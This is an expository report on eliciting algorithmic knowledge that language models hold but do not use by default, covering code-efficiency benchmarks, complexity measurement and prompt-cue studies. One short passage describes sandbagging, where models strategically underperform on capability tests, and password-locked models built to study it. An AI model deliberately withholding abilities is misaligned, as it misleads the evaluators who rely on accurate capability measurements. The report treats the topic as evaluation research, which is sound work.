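# Eliciting algorithmic knowledge that language models hold but do not use by default

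## Knowing an algorithm, choosing it and implementing it

When asked to write a program, a large language model often produces one that is correct but slow, because the program tries or recomputes every case where a better algorithm would skip most of the work. If someone asks the same model whether a faster method exists, it can often name one and explain it. In some sense, the model had the knowledge available but did not use it when simply asked for a program.

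*Elicitation* means getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether through a different prompt, tools or a little extra training. An experimenter can try to elicit an algorithm just by asking about faster methods, but the result is hard to interpret. The question may bring out what the model already knew, or it may supply part of the answer, and the finished program can look the same either way.

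### One task, three programs

*ICS 161* (1996), the lecture notes for a UC Irvine course on algorithms, describes an algorithm as "the outline or idea behind a program". The notes begin with the Fibonacci numbers, a toy problem also used in experiments on language models. The sequence starts with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it, which gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Suppose the task is to compute F(36), which is 14,930,352.

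The most direct program for computing Fibonacci numbers follows their definition. To find F(36), a function calls itself for F(35) and F(34), and each call does the same until it reaches F(1) or F(0). This is naive recursion, in which no call reuses another's result. The program therefore computes F(34) twice, F(33) three times and F(2) more than nine million times. Computing F(n) takes one call plus all the calls for F(n − 1) and F(n − 2), for a total of 2F(n+1) − 1. OEIS's *A001595*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, lists these totals, and for n = 36 the total is 48,315,633. Naive recursion is a form of *brute force*, which means solving a problem by trying or recomputing every case without using the problem's structure to skip work.

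A loop does much better. It keeps the last two numbers, adds them, moves up one place and repeats, which takes 35 additions.

The third program uses the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). When this matrix is raised to the power n, the top right entry of the result is F(n). Repeated squaring computes the power in few multiplications because each squaring doubles the exponent. Five squarings give the powers 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and since 36 = 32 + 4, one more multiplication gives the 36th power.

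| Method | Work for n = 20 | Work for n = 36 | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive recursion | 21,891 function calls | 48,315,633 function calls | O(2ⁿ) |
| Loop | 19 additions | 35 additions | O(n) |
| Repeated squaring | 5 matrix multiplications | 6 matrix multiplications | O(log n) |

The last column gives each method's *time complexity*, which is how its running time grows with the input size n. *Computing Fibonacci numbers efficiently* (Miller, Rysmakhanov and Sheafification of G, 2025) defines a running time as O(f(n)) if, for large enough n, it stays below some constant multiple of f(n). The notation ignores constant factors, so n steps and 100n steps are both O(n). For naive recursion, O(2ⁿ) is only an upper bound, and the running time grows by a factor of about 1.618 each time n increases by one.

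Constant factors still matter at the input sizes people use. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications and four additions, so the six products needed to compute the 36th number by repeated squaring take 72 operations, while the loop takes 35 additions. The loop is the better program here, and repeated squaring is faster only for larger n. A model that writes the loop has therefore not obviously done anything wrong.

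All three programs pass a small test. In *The Invisible Lottery*, a study of how incidental wording affects a model's choice of algorithm, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) point out that tests with n up to 20 don't separate slow Fibonacci programs from fast ones. They added a stress test with n = 36 and a limit of one second, but 407 of the 443 programs that their classifier labelled as naive recursion still passed. Naive recursion makes about 48 million calls at n = 36, more than ordinary Python can manage in a second, so either some labels were wrong or the limit was loosely enforced.

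### Prompts, sampling and a little notation

A *prompt* is the text a model receives before it answers. The *default prompt* states only the task, without asking for speed or hinting at a method. The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. Because of this drawing, called *sampling*, the same prompt can produce a loop on one run and a recursion on the next. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero should prevent this variation but doesn't do so completely. Narula and colleagues ran 5,674 combinations of model, task and wording at temperature zero, most of them five times each, and 16.5% of the combinations still produced programs from more than one *algorithm family*, a class of programs that solve the task by the same basic method.

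"The algorithm the model uses" is therefore shorthand for a distribution, and it helps to write it as one:

P(a | task, prompt)

This is the chance that a given model, at given sampling settings, uses algorithm family a when it receives that task in that prompt. To estimate it, an experimenter runs the prompt repeatedly, sorts the programs by family and counts. The effect of a prompt is the change from the default:

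effect on a = P(a | task, prompt) − P(a | task, default prompt)

Narula and colleagues gave the Fibonacci task to 15 configurations of models from 2024 and 2025. With no added cue, none of the programs they could classify used the matrix method. When they added a plainly worded cue that the code was time-critical, 40.6% did. Other phrasings of the same message raised the share by 14 to 17 percentage points.

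P counts attempts, whether or not the code works. The usual measure of correctness is *pass@1*, the share of problems for which a single sampled program passes the tests. Pass@1 doesn't measure speed, so a slow program and a fast one score the same if both pass.

### Three separate abilities

To produce a fast, working program from the default prompt, a model needs *recall* (being able to describe a fast algorithm), *selection* (choosing it without being told to) and *implementation* (writing working code for it). A model can fall short at any one of these while managing the other two.

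An example of failed recall comes from competitive programming. In *Idea First, Code Later*, Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) had models write an *editorial*, the kind of explanation contest organisers publish of how to solve a problem, before any code. One problem concerned polyominoes, shapes made of unit squares. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from early 2025, correctly planned to go through every rotation and position of the shapes, and then to count overlaps by scanning the grid cell by cell. The organisers' solution skips most of this scanning because a convex polyomino on a board of m columns and n rows has at most O(m + n) boundary cells, and the program can ignore the rest of the grid. DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned this, and the expert who graded its editorial counted it as incorrect because the algorithm was sound but too slow for the contest's limits.

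In the Fibonacci task, some models knew the matrix method and could implement it but did not choose it by default. They switched to it when told that the code was time-critical, a remark that doesn't mention matrices, so they must have supplied the method themselves. At least 94% of programs passed the tests under every speed phrasing. Calling this a failure of selection may be too strong, because most of the default programs were loops or recursions that store their results, both O(n). Substring search is a clearer example of such a failure. Narula and colleagues found a naive scan in 40% of the default programs they classified and in none of those written under a cue for speed.

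In the same study, when the prompt cast GPT-5 as a computer science professor who prefers algorithms with proven bounds, the model attempted the matrix method in four of five runs (P = 0.8 for the most sophisticated family), but all five programs failed their tests. When the prompt asked for matrix exponentiation by name, GPT-5 used it in all five runs and passed every time. Five runs per prompt is a small sample, but the results suggest that whether a model can implement an algorithm depends on the prompt almost as much as whether it chooses that algorithm. Most of the mistakes were trivial. Of the 17 programs across all models that attempted the matrix method and failed, 15 went wrong at n ≤ 2, where the answer needs no algorithm.

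A model can also describe a correct algorithm but fail to implement it efficiently. Hadhoud and colleagues had an expert grade 22 editorials from a single contest, half written by DeepSeek-R1 and half by GPT-5. Fifteen described a correct algorithm, and 12 of those led to accepted programs. Of the other three programs, two exceeded the time limit and one crashed. In this small sample, none of the seven faulty editorials led to an accepted program.

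### The basic exchange

A short conversation can separate the three abilities. The user first asks, "Is there a faster method, and what is it?" After the model answers, the user says, "Now write it."

The first question tests recall. In the second step, the prompt already contains the model's own description of the method, so the model has little left to select and its code mostly tests implementation. Comparing that code with what the model writes from the default prompt tests selection. Suppose a model's default program for Fibonacci uses naive recursion. When asked about faster methods, the model replies that a loop holding the last two values needs only n − 1 additions, and it then writes that loop correctly. The model could recall and implement the faster method, so its default program was slow because of selection.

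Hadhoud and colleagues write the two steps as functions. The model first produces an editorial from the problem, E = f(problem), and then a program from the problem and the editorial, C = g(problem, E). If the model writes E, the procedure is a *method-first prompt*, and all the knowledge in the program comes from the model. The second step is the same when a human expert writes E, but E is then a *hint*, which is information about the right algorithm that the model did not produce.

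The opening question is also not perfectly neutral, because it mentions speed, which the default prompt doesn't, and suggests that a better method may exist. A model might take this as a sign that its usual answer is inadequate and search longer. The question doesn't hint at what the method is, as "Could you do this by squaring a matrix?" would, so it seems fair to count a success as elicitation. But in the Fibonacci experiment, speed cues changed the choice of algorithm without any request to name a method first, so the word "faster" alone may account for some of the exchange's effect.

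### Why an answer comes out slow

Models may fail to use an algorithm because they don't know it. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 3,000 new problems, each designed to need exactly one algorithm. DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale, a reasoning model from late 2025, scored 92% on problems that need unoptimised methods such as brute-force search. It scored 49% on problems that need global optimisation methods such as dynamic programming, which solves each overlapping subproblem once and stores the answer. Missing knowledge probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Sun and colleagues also found models starting on a correct design and abandoning it partway, which looks more like bad selection than missing knowledge.

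A model may also know an algorithm but not choose it. The best measurements of the gap between stored and used knowledge come from outside programming. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it in a context like the one where it would have appeared in training. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered questions without reasoning first. When thinking-optimised models were allowed to reason, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not produce directly, compared with 5 to 15% of the facts they had not encoded. It isn't safe to assume that algorithms behave like facts, but if they do, a single failed question is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a method. DeepSeek-R1 may well have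 encoded the polyomino bound.

*Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) similarly distinguishes answers a model has lost from answers it merely doesn't prefer. Hou and Tang gave six open-weight models puzzles with several correct solutions, and the models kept returning the same one. On puzzles with six solutions, the three main models gave the least frequent solution in only 4 to 10% of free attempts, but in 95 to 100% of attempts when added clues ruled out the others. As Hou and Tang note, a clue also makes the puzzle easier, so this test has the same problem as hints. They partly address this by asking four of the models for a different solution without giving any new facts. The models covered 56 to 75% of the solution sets by the second reply. This request is fairly close to a programmer asking "is there another way?", though a puzzle with several equally good answers is an easier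 test than a task where one method is much harder to write.

The remaining possibility is *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately withholds an ability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for offensive hacking, cites evidence that models can strategically underperform on tests. To study the problem under controlled conditions, researchers train password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password.

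If the model names a fast method that the prompt did not contain, and then writes it, the basic exchange shows that the model had the knowledge. A failed exchange is inconclusive, because the model may lack the knowledge, may be withholding it, or may have needed a different question to bring it out. For the same reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* treats any capability test as a lower bound that depends on the prompts, tools and training the tester tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what models can do, goes further and argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation used is a claim about a testing configuration. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between a model's score under the default prompt and its score under the best elicitation anyone has tried.

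Stronger elicitation doesn't necessarily bring that lower bound closer to the truth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) warns that heavy elicitation, such as extensive training on the kind of task being tested, may give a model abilities it did not have before. Too little elicitation leaves room for sandbagging. Knowledge that a model holds but does not select, the subject from here on, should need very little elicitation, and a question that doesn't name the method should be enough.

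## Measuring which algorithm a program uses

To estimate P(a | task, prompt), an experimenter has to identify which algorithm each of a model's programs uses. Pass@1 isn't enough for this, because a slow program passes the same tests as a fast one unless a test has a time limit and an input large enough to make the slow program exceed it.

Contest organisers choose their inputs to separate fast algorithms from slow ones. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether models can write code with a required time complexity, gives the example of a problem with n up to 300,000 and a one-second limit. An O(n²) program needs roughly 10¹¹ operations and runs out of time, while an O(n log n) program needs a few million. If the organisers set looser bounds, both programs pass. Ordinary coding benchmarks can be looser still. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu,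 Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced larger tests for problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, and 34 of HumanEval's own reference solutions exceeded the time limit on these tests.

A wrong algorithm can even pass weak tests. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *ALGOBENCH*, describe a knapsack problem that needed dynamic programming. The program must pick the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Every sampled program passed the tests, but all of them used a greedy rule, taking the items with the best value per unit of weight first, which doesn't always find the best set.

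### Reading the code

The most direct check is to read the program, and software can partly automate this. It turns the code into an *abstract syntax tree*, which records how loops, function calls and expressions are nested. Two nested loops that each run n times suggest O(n²) time. The software can also search for code typical of a particular algorithm. For example, a function that splits a range at its midpoint and calls itself on both halves suggests a *segment tree*, which stores results for nested ranges so that a query or update touches only O(log n) of them.

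The weakness of this method is that the time a line takes depends on what the language does when the line runs. Chambon and colleagues give several examples from Python. Checking whether each of n items appears in a collection takes linear time overall if the collection is a set and quadratic time if it is a list, even though the line that does the check is the same. Removing the first item of a list looks like a single step, but Python shifts every remaining item, so a loop that looks linear can be quadratic. A loop can also look slower than it is. Building a string one character at a time looks quadratic because each addition seems to copy the whole string, but Python usually extends the string in place, which makes the loop linear.

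Small details can also change the algorithm family. One extra line that stores earlier results takes the naive Fibonacci recursion from exponential to linear time, and a classifier that misses the line will mislabel the program. This might explain why some programs labeled as naive recursion passed Narula and colleagues' stress test.

### Timing the code as the input grows

The alternative is to run the program on inputs of increasing size. In the simplest version, the experimenter measures the running time T at n and again at 2n, and then divides. If T(n) = c·n², the ratio is

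T(2n) / T(n) = c·(2n)² / (c·n²) = 4

whatever the constant c. For an O(n log n) program the ratio is 2·log(2n)/log(n), which is about 2.15 when n doubles from 10,000 to 20,000. A linear program gives 2 and a cubic one gives 8.

The ratio doesn't change when the same algorithm runs faster, because c cancels. For example, if compiling a Python program (translating it into machine instructions in advance) cuts its time per step from 50 nanoseconds to 0.5, the ratio stays the same.

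| Program | Time at n = 10,000 | Time at n = 20,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(n²), interpreted | 5 s | 20 s | 4 |
| O(n²), compiled | 0.05 s | 0.2 s | 4 |
| O(n log n), interpreted | 0.0066 s | 0.0143 s | 2.15 |

The compiled program is 100 times faster than the original but still quadratic. So a 100-fold speed-up between a model's first and second attempts doesn't by itself show that the model changed its algorithm. In this example, the compiled quadratic program beats the O(n log n) one for n below about 1,000.

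Startup time can make the ratio misleading. If the compiled program also needs one second to start, its two times become 1.05 and 1.2 seconds, and the ratio of 1.14 looks better than linear. Larger inputs fix this. Algorithms that are slow only on particular inputs are harder to detect. Qiu and colleagues point out that a naive search for a string of length m in a text of length n takes O(n + m) time on random strings but O(nm) in the worst case. Substring search was the clearest failure of selection in Narula and colleagues' experiments, and timing on random text would not have revealed it.

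Exponential programs are also hard to measure by doubling n. The naive Fibonacci recursion would not finish in any practical amount of time at n = 1,000, so it is better to raise n by one and look for a ratio near 1.618 between successive running times. Even good timings identify only a growth rate. Two different sorting algorithms can both be O(n log n), so finding out which one the model wrote requires reading the code.

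### AlgoBench's three-layer verifier

Song and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence. They built their benchmark, AlgoBench, by changing contest problems with known solutions so that each problem's original algorithm fails. In one source problem, the program must compute sums over ranges of a fixed list. The standard solution stores running totals, called prefix sums, so that each answer takes one subtraction. In the changed version, updates between queries add a number to a whole range, and each query is for a range's maximum instead of its sum. Prefix sums no longer work, and the reference solution uses a segment tree.

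The verifier checks a submitted program in three layers:

1. It estimates time and memory use from the syntax tree, using loop nesting, recursion and the size of the tables the program creates.
2. It looks for structural signs of the expected algorithm and of the old one, which it forbids.
3. It runs the program at six input sizes, doubling from 1,000 to 32,000, takes the median of five runs at each size and fits a curve.

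The curve in the third layer is

T(n) = c·n^α·(log n)^γ

where α is the power of n and γ allows for logarithmic factors. Taking logarithms gives log T = log c + α·log n + γ·log log n, which ordinary linear regression can fit. The verifier marks a program as too slow if the fitted α exceeds the target by more than 0.15. It also uses T(2n)/T(n) as a check on growth.

The tolerance of 0.15 is easily tight enough to separate n² from n log n, but not n log n from n. For n between 1,000 and 32,000, n log n matches a multiple of n^1.12 to within about 2%, so ordinary timing noise can shift weight between α and γ. An exponent of 1.12 is also within the tolerance for a linear target. This doesn't matter for most questions about brute force.

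A program counts as optimal in time only if it is correct and passes all three layers. If the evidence is incomplete, the verifier labels the program uncertain. Song and colleagues tested the verifier on 280 labelled programs: 80 optimal reference solutions, 80 solutions that used the old algorithm, 60 brute-force programs and 60 programs written by models.

| Evidence used | Agreement with labels | Wrongly called optimal | Wrongly called suboptimal | Uncertain |
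|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime only | 74.5% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| Syntax tree only | 86.9% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| Syntax tree and algorithm signs | 89.2% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| All three layers | 91.8% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 6.4% |

Timing alone did worst, and adding it to the other two layers helped only a little. The figures for the full verifier add up to 103.9%, so the categories must overlap or one of the numbers is wrong. The test was also probably easier than real use, since 220 of the 280 programs were deliberate examples of a good or bad solution, and only 60 came from models. The second layer checks for a particular algorithm, so a model that finds a different method with the same time complexity may get no credit.

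Song and colleagues build three main measures on the verifier:

- *OptT* is the share of submissions that are correct and meet the target time complexity.
- *TrapRate* is the share of incorrect submissions that reuse the source problem's algorithm. It leaves out correct programs, so a model that fails only twice, both times with the old algorithm, has a TrapRate of 100%.
- *GapT* compares the fitted exponents with the target exponents. For each program the ratio is (α + ε)/(α* + ε), where α* is the target and ε is one millionth, and GapT is the geometric mean of these ratios.

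A GapT of 1 means the exponents match on average. If half the programs are quadratic where a linear one was possible, and the other half are linear, GapT is √2, or about 1.41. The measure fails when the best method is logarithmic, as in the Fibonacci task. The target exponent is zero, so a reasonable loop with α = 1 gets a ratio of about a million.

OptT can't exceed pass@1 by definition, but Song and colleagues report an OptT of 63.6% and a pass@1 of 44.3% for GPT-4o-mini (2024). They may have counted a problem as solved optimally if any of five samples qualified, which would make OptT comparable with pass@5.

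### BigO(Bench)'s profiler

Chambon and colleagues infer time complexity from measurements alone. Their profiler takes a Python program and an example input and enlarges the input by a factor of up to 3,000. It grows each part of the input separately and then several parts together, which lets it distinguish O(n + m) from O(n × m). It records time and memory on every run, fits each complexity class on a fixed list to the results, and picks the class with the smallest error after a penalty for more complicated classes. Chambon and colleagues used it to label 1,190,250 human solutions to 3,105 contest problems.

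A person checked 125 of the profiler's labels for time and 125 for space (memory use), and agreed with 84% of the time labels and 82% of the space labels. With samples of this size, either figure could be off by six or seven points. Some of the error is random, since repeated runs on the same human-written solutions gave consistent labels 91.9% of the time for time complexity and 89.1% for space. On programs written by Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, two runs agreed about 97% of the time. Many of the disagreements were between neighbouring classes such as O(n) and O(n log n), but the profiler also sometimes switched between O(n) and O(n²).

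The profiler also makes systematic errors. It tests programs only on the inputs it generates, so it misses a worst case that needs a specially designed input. For example, Python's sets become slow when they hold numbers chosen to collide in the set's internal table, but randomly grown inputs almost never cause such collisions. The measured class is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case.

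The benchmark's main test gives a model a contest problem and a required complexity class. The model succeeds if its program is correct and the profiler measures the required class. Chambon and colleagues write in their introduction that DeepSeek-R1 solves over 70% of contest problems but scores 4.8% when the prompt demands a given complexity. In their results table, both numbers belong to two smaller models, built on Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.

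The 4.8% score is *All@1*, a very strict metric. Each problem has several possible complexity classes, taken from the human solutions, and the model must write one program for each. It gets credit for the problem only if every program is correct and in the right class. *Best@1* counts only the fastest class, and the benchmark's version of pass@1 averages over the classes.

| Model | Correct, no class required | Required class, average | Fastest class (Best@1) | All classes (All@1) |
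|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 29.2% | 46.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron-Ultra 253B | 80.0% | 33.5% | 51.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 29.1% | 43.5% | 6.5% |

A rough calculation shows why the strict score is so low. The time test set has 640 solutions for 311 problems, or about two classes per problem. If DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B averages 29.2% over two classes and scores 46.5% on the faster one, it must score about 12% on the slower one. Multiplying 46.5% by 12% gives 5.6%, close to the actual 4.8%.

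The model loses most of its All@1 score by failing to write the slower program. Chambon and colleagues found that reasoning models kept returning the optimal solution when asked for a less efficient one, though the models could have met many of these requests by adding an unnecessary sort to a linear-time program. This failure to follow an unusual instruction is weak evidence about whether a model can produce a fast algorithm when someone wants one. Best@1 is more relevant to that question, and the drop from 70.1% to 46.5% is still large. Some of the drop presumably comes from correct programs that are too slow, and some from profiler errors.

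Naming the required class may not help much either. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, reached the fastest class on 19.0% of problems when the prompt stated no requirement and on 20.3% when it stated one.

The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and Qwen3 32B has the best All@1 score among them, at 6.5%. With ten attempts instead of one, it reaches 26.1%. When Chambon and colleagues replaced "big-O" in the prompt with "big-Theta", a notation for a tight bound on growth, the All@1 score of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, rose from 8.3% to 11.7%. None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026.

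### eff@k and programs that run out of time

Qiu and colleagues measure efficiency on a continuous scale. Their benchmark, ENAMEL, has 142 HumanEval problems, each with a fast reference solution by a human expert. Every problem has a level of small tests for correctness, and then three levels with larger and larger inputs. At each of these three levels, a correct program gets the score

f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t*)

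where t is the program's slowest time at that level, t* is the reference solution's slowest time and T is the time limit. The limit is twice the reference solution's slowest time over all levels. A program that matches the reference gets 1, and one that reaches the limit gets 0. The overall score e is a weighted average over the levels:

e = (3f₁ + 3f₂ + 4f₃) / 10

An incorrect program gets e = 0. For a model that writes k programs, *eff@k* is the expected score of the best one:

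eff@k = E[max(e₁, …, e_k)]

In practice, Qiu and colleagues draw n programs, where n is at least k, and average the best score over every possible set of k. If three programs score 0, 0.3 and 0.9, then eff@1 is their mean, 0.4. The best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so eff@2 is 0.7. With the scores sorted from lowest to highest, the general formula is

eff@k ≈ Σ C(r−1, k−1) / C(n, k) · e₍ᵣ₎, summed from r = k to n

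where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and e₍ᵣ₎ is the r-th lowest score.

The formula for f accounts for *right-censoring*. When the tester stops a program at the time limit T, we know only that the program would have taken at least T. A simple speed-up score divides the reference time by the recorded time, so a program with an infinite loop can score up to 0.5 when the limit is twice the reference time. Qiu and colleagues' formula gives it zero at that level and at the higher levels, which the tester skips. The choice of score changed their ranking of models. GPT-4 came second by eff@1 but fourth by speed-up, behind Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B.

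On the Fibonacci task, the correctness tests use n up to 10, and the three levels go up to 30, 9,000 and 10,000. Naive recursion passes the correctness tests, so it counts towards pass@k, but it earns little or no efficiency score. A loop passes the first level and times out at the second, for a score of about 0.3. The matrix method passes the second level but not the third, which requires a faster O(log n) method based on doubling.

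The matrix example shows why eff@k can't identify an algorithm by itself. The last two methods are both O(log n) but score differently because of constant factors. Another problem is to count uppercase vowels at even positions in a string. Models averaged 0.50 on pass@1 but only 0.03 on eff@1, because the expert had used an obscure built-in function that is much faster than straightforward counting.

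GPT-4 was about as efficient as HumanEval's own reference solutions, with an eff@1 of 0.454 compared with their 0.455. The gap between GPT-4's eff@1 and its pass@1 of 0.831 therefore does not show a large shortfall in efficiency. The score also depends on the time limit. GPT-4 Turbo's eff@1 rose from 0.421 to 0.541 as Qiu and colleagues raised the limit from 1.5 to 3.5 times the reference time.

The choice of test inputs can matter even more. A slow method of checking whether a number is prime scored 0.91 on random inputs and 0.17 on inputs the expert chose. A fast but incorrect method scored 1.25 on random inputs, above the reference solution, and 0 on the expert's inputs.

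### How labelling errors affect a comparison

An experimenter who wants to know whether a prompt changes the choice of algorithm can tolerate some labelling errors, as long as the errors are equally common under both prompts. Suppose the true share of fast programs is p, and a classifier recognises a fast program with probability s and mistakes a slow one for fast with probability f. The measured share is then

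s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p

and the measured difference between two prompts is the true difference multiplied by (s − f). With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a rise from 20% to 60% looks like a rise from 22% to 56%. The errors make the effect look smaller but don't create one. Chambon and colleagues found much the same when comparing models. They randomly changed about 15% of the profiler's time-complexity verdicts on generated code, and the scores of all 12 models fell by between 14.2% and 14.6% of their original value. Only one of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

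This reasoning fails if the prompt changes the style of the code as well as the algorithm. A request for speed might lead a model to use compiled libraries or unusual built-in functions. These are harder to classify from the code and can hide quadratic growth at moderate input sizes. If f rises from 0.05 to 0.15 for this reason, the measured share of fast programs rises from 22% to 30% even though the true share stays at 20%. To detect this error, the experimenter would need to check a sample of programs from each prompt by hand.

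## Which algorithms models choose when nobody asks for speed

Programmers often describe a task without mentioning speed, so a model's choice of method depends on the rest of the prompt. Narula and colleagues, whose Fibonacci and substring results appear earlier in this report, ran the largest study of this choice. In 46,535 runs on 11 tasks, they kept each task description fixed and varied only an incidental remark, which they call a *cue*.

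### How the experiment worked

Each prompt contained a task description, a function signature and an example. Most also had one cue, such as one that began with "Performance Critical" and made execution speed the top priority. The default prompt was the same but without the cue. Eight tasks, such as substring search and finding shortest paths in a graph, came from textbooks. The other three resembled production work: a cache, a moving sum and a rate limiter, which decides whether a user has made too many requests recently.

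There were 19 types of cue. Some were relevant to the choice of algorithm, such as a stated priority (speed, memory, readability or correctness), a persona for the model to adopt or a description of the project. Others were irrelevant, such as team names, colour themes and random identifiers.

Together, the tasks and cues made 1,135 conditions. Five models available through an online service (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7) wrote five programs for each condition. The other ten configurations were open-weight models, some of them compressed, and each wrote one program per condition at temperature zero. A typical percentage from the study is therefore based on only 35 programs, 25 of them from the five online models. If one of those five models switches algorithm in all five runs, the percentage moves by 14 points.

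The classifier looks for task-specific patterns in each program's syntax tree. It left 5.2% of programs unlabelled because no algorithm family fitted well enough. A check of 100 programs found 87% agreement with its labels, ranging from about 82% for expression parsing to 95% for tree traversal. Most disagreements were between similar families, such as two styles of dynamic programming. Jangra and Muresan (2026) point out in *DivAlgo* that having to write patterns by hand for every task limited the study to 11 tasks.

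Some of the Fibonacci labels still look wrong. Under one phrasing of a time-critical cue, GPT-5's programs were most often labelled as naive recursion, the slowest method. GPT-5 may instead have been writing *fast doubling*, which computes F(n) from two values near n/2 and takes O(log n) steps. The classifier has no family for this method, and its code can look like recursion that doesn't store results. That would also explain why so many programs labelled as naive recursion passed the stress test at n = 36. The Fibonacci task is therefore a poor guide to how often models use brute force.

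### How stated priorities change the use of brute force

Three other tasks are easier to interpret because each has an obvious brute-force method. In the moving-sum task, the program must return the sum of every run of k consecutive numbers in a list. Brute force adds up each run from scratch, while a sliding window keeps one total, adding the number that enters the window and subtracting the one that leaves. For a list of 100,000 numbers and k = 1,000, brute force needs about 99 million additions and the sliding window about 200,000 additions and subtractions.

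For substring search, brute force compares the pattern with the text at every position. For the rate limiter, it rescans the earlier requests whenever a new one arrives. The table gives the share of classified programs that used brute force under each stated priority.

| Priority in the prompt | Moving sum | Substring search | Rate limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 40% | 5% |
| Speed | 3% | 0% | 0% |
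| Correctness | 50% | 24% | 18% |
| Readability | 58% | 57% | 19% |
| Memory | 19% | 89% | 25% |

Brute force was a common default for substring search but not for the other two tasks. In the moving-sum task, the sliding window's share was 86% by default, 97% under the speed cue, 47% under the correctness cue and 42% under the readability cue. Most of the 50-point gap between the speed and correctness cues therefore comes from the correctness cue making programs slower.

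The slower choices were often reasonable responses to the cue. Recomputing each sum suits the correctness cue because it avoids the rounding errors that a sliding window can accumulate when the numbers have decimals. Without a cue, 94% of shortest-path programs used Dijkstra's algorithm, which is fast but can fail if a connection has a negative length. Under the correctness cue, half switched to the slower Bellman–Ford algorithm, which handles negative lengths. For substring search, brute force suits a request to save memory because it stores no tables.

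The speed cue eliminated brute force from substring search, mostly because more programs called Python's built-in search, whose share rose from 46% to 68%. The share using Knuth–Morris–Pratt, a textbook method that avoids rereading the text, rose only from 14% to 21%. Some models may have written a naive scan by default because they thought the task required them to write the search by hand. If so, the default reflects how they interpreted the task more than what they know.

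These percentages include programs that failed their tests. Under the memory cue, 71% of rate limiters counted requests in buckets of time, but only 11% of all rate limiters passed. The task required an exact count over a moving period, and buckets discard the exact times. Only 26% of moving-sum programs passed under the same cue. In these two conditions, the percentages show what models attempted but are weak evidence of how they choose among correct methods.

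Models also switched algorithms in tests where every program passed, so pass@1 stayed the same. Narula and colleagues tried three cues on four HumanEval problems with three models, and the algorithm changed in 5 of the 12 model–problem pairs. One problem asks for all the prime numbers below n. Under a performance cue, Claude used the sieve of Eratosthenes, which crosses out multiples of each prime, in all five runs. Under a readability cue, it used trial division, which tests each number separately, in all five.

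### Do irrelevant cues matter?

Narula and colleagues report that irrelevant cues shifted the choice of algorithm by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 67 for cues that bear on the choice. The 26-point figure needs care because each shift is the difference between an algorithm's highest and lowest share across all cues of one type, for a given model and task. The median shift for irrelevant cues was zero, so they changed nothing in at least half of the cases.

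The range also includes random variation. With five runs per cue, one unusual program produces a 20-point difference, which exceeds the study's 15-point threshold for an effect. If a model used a second algorithm in 10% of its runs regardless of the cue, the expected range across ten cues would be 33 points, assuming independent runs. The real runs were more consistent than this, since most sets of five at temperature zero contained only one algorithm family. Noise therefore probably doesn't explain all 26 points, but it must explain some of them.

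The temperature tests have the same problem. The open-weight models ran once per cue, so each range was either 0 or 100 points. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the average range across all cue types rose from 50 points at temperature zero to 65 at temperature one. More randomness would raise the average even if the cues had no more influence.

Better evidence comes from comparing Fibonacci programs written with and without a random identifier in the prompt. The loop that keeps only the last two numbers appeared in 35% of programs written without an identifier and in 68% to 84% of those written with one, depending on the identifier. The default share varies between batches, but even the 46% found in other default runs is well below 68%. Adding the identifier, a meaningless line, seems to have pushed models towards this loop, which is the standard solution.

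In an elicitation experiment, if adding a question about speed improves the programs, some of the improvement might come from adding any text at all. The experimenter can check this with a *placebo prompt*, which adds text of similar length that carries no information about the method.

### Expert personas and named algorithms

Personas had some of the largest effects in the study. When the prompt cast the model as a computer science professor, 43% of Fibonacci programs used matrix exponentiation, but the code became less reliable, with 80% of all programs passing. For a competitive programmer, the figures were 31% and 86%. When the prompt described a junior developer who preferred simple approaches, every program used the loop and passed.

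Under the professor persona, 80% of 35 runs passed, so seven failed. GPT-5 wrote five of the failed programs, and the other 14 configurations combined accounted for the remaining two. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the matrix method under the same persona and passed every time. Narula and colleagues therefore treat expert personas as a risk for particular models and tasks. Across all the tasks and cues they tested, the use of sophisticated algorithms had almost no correlation with the pass rate (r ≈ 0.09).

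The effect may not last even for one model. In the main experiment, GPT-4o responded to the professor persona with two matrix programs, two that filled in a table of results, and one labelled naive recursion. When Narula and colleagues later repeated the prompt 20 times, GPT-4o wrote the loop every time. They suggest that the provider had changed the model in between.

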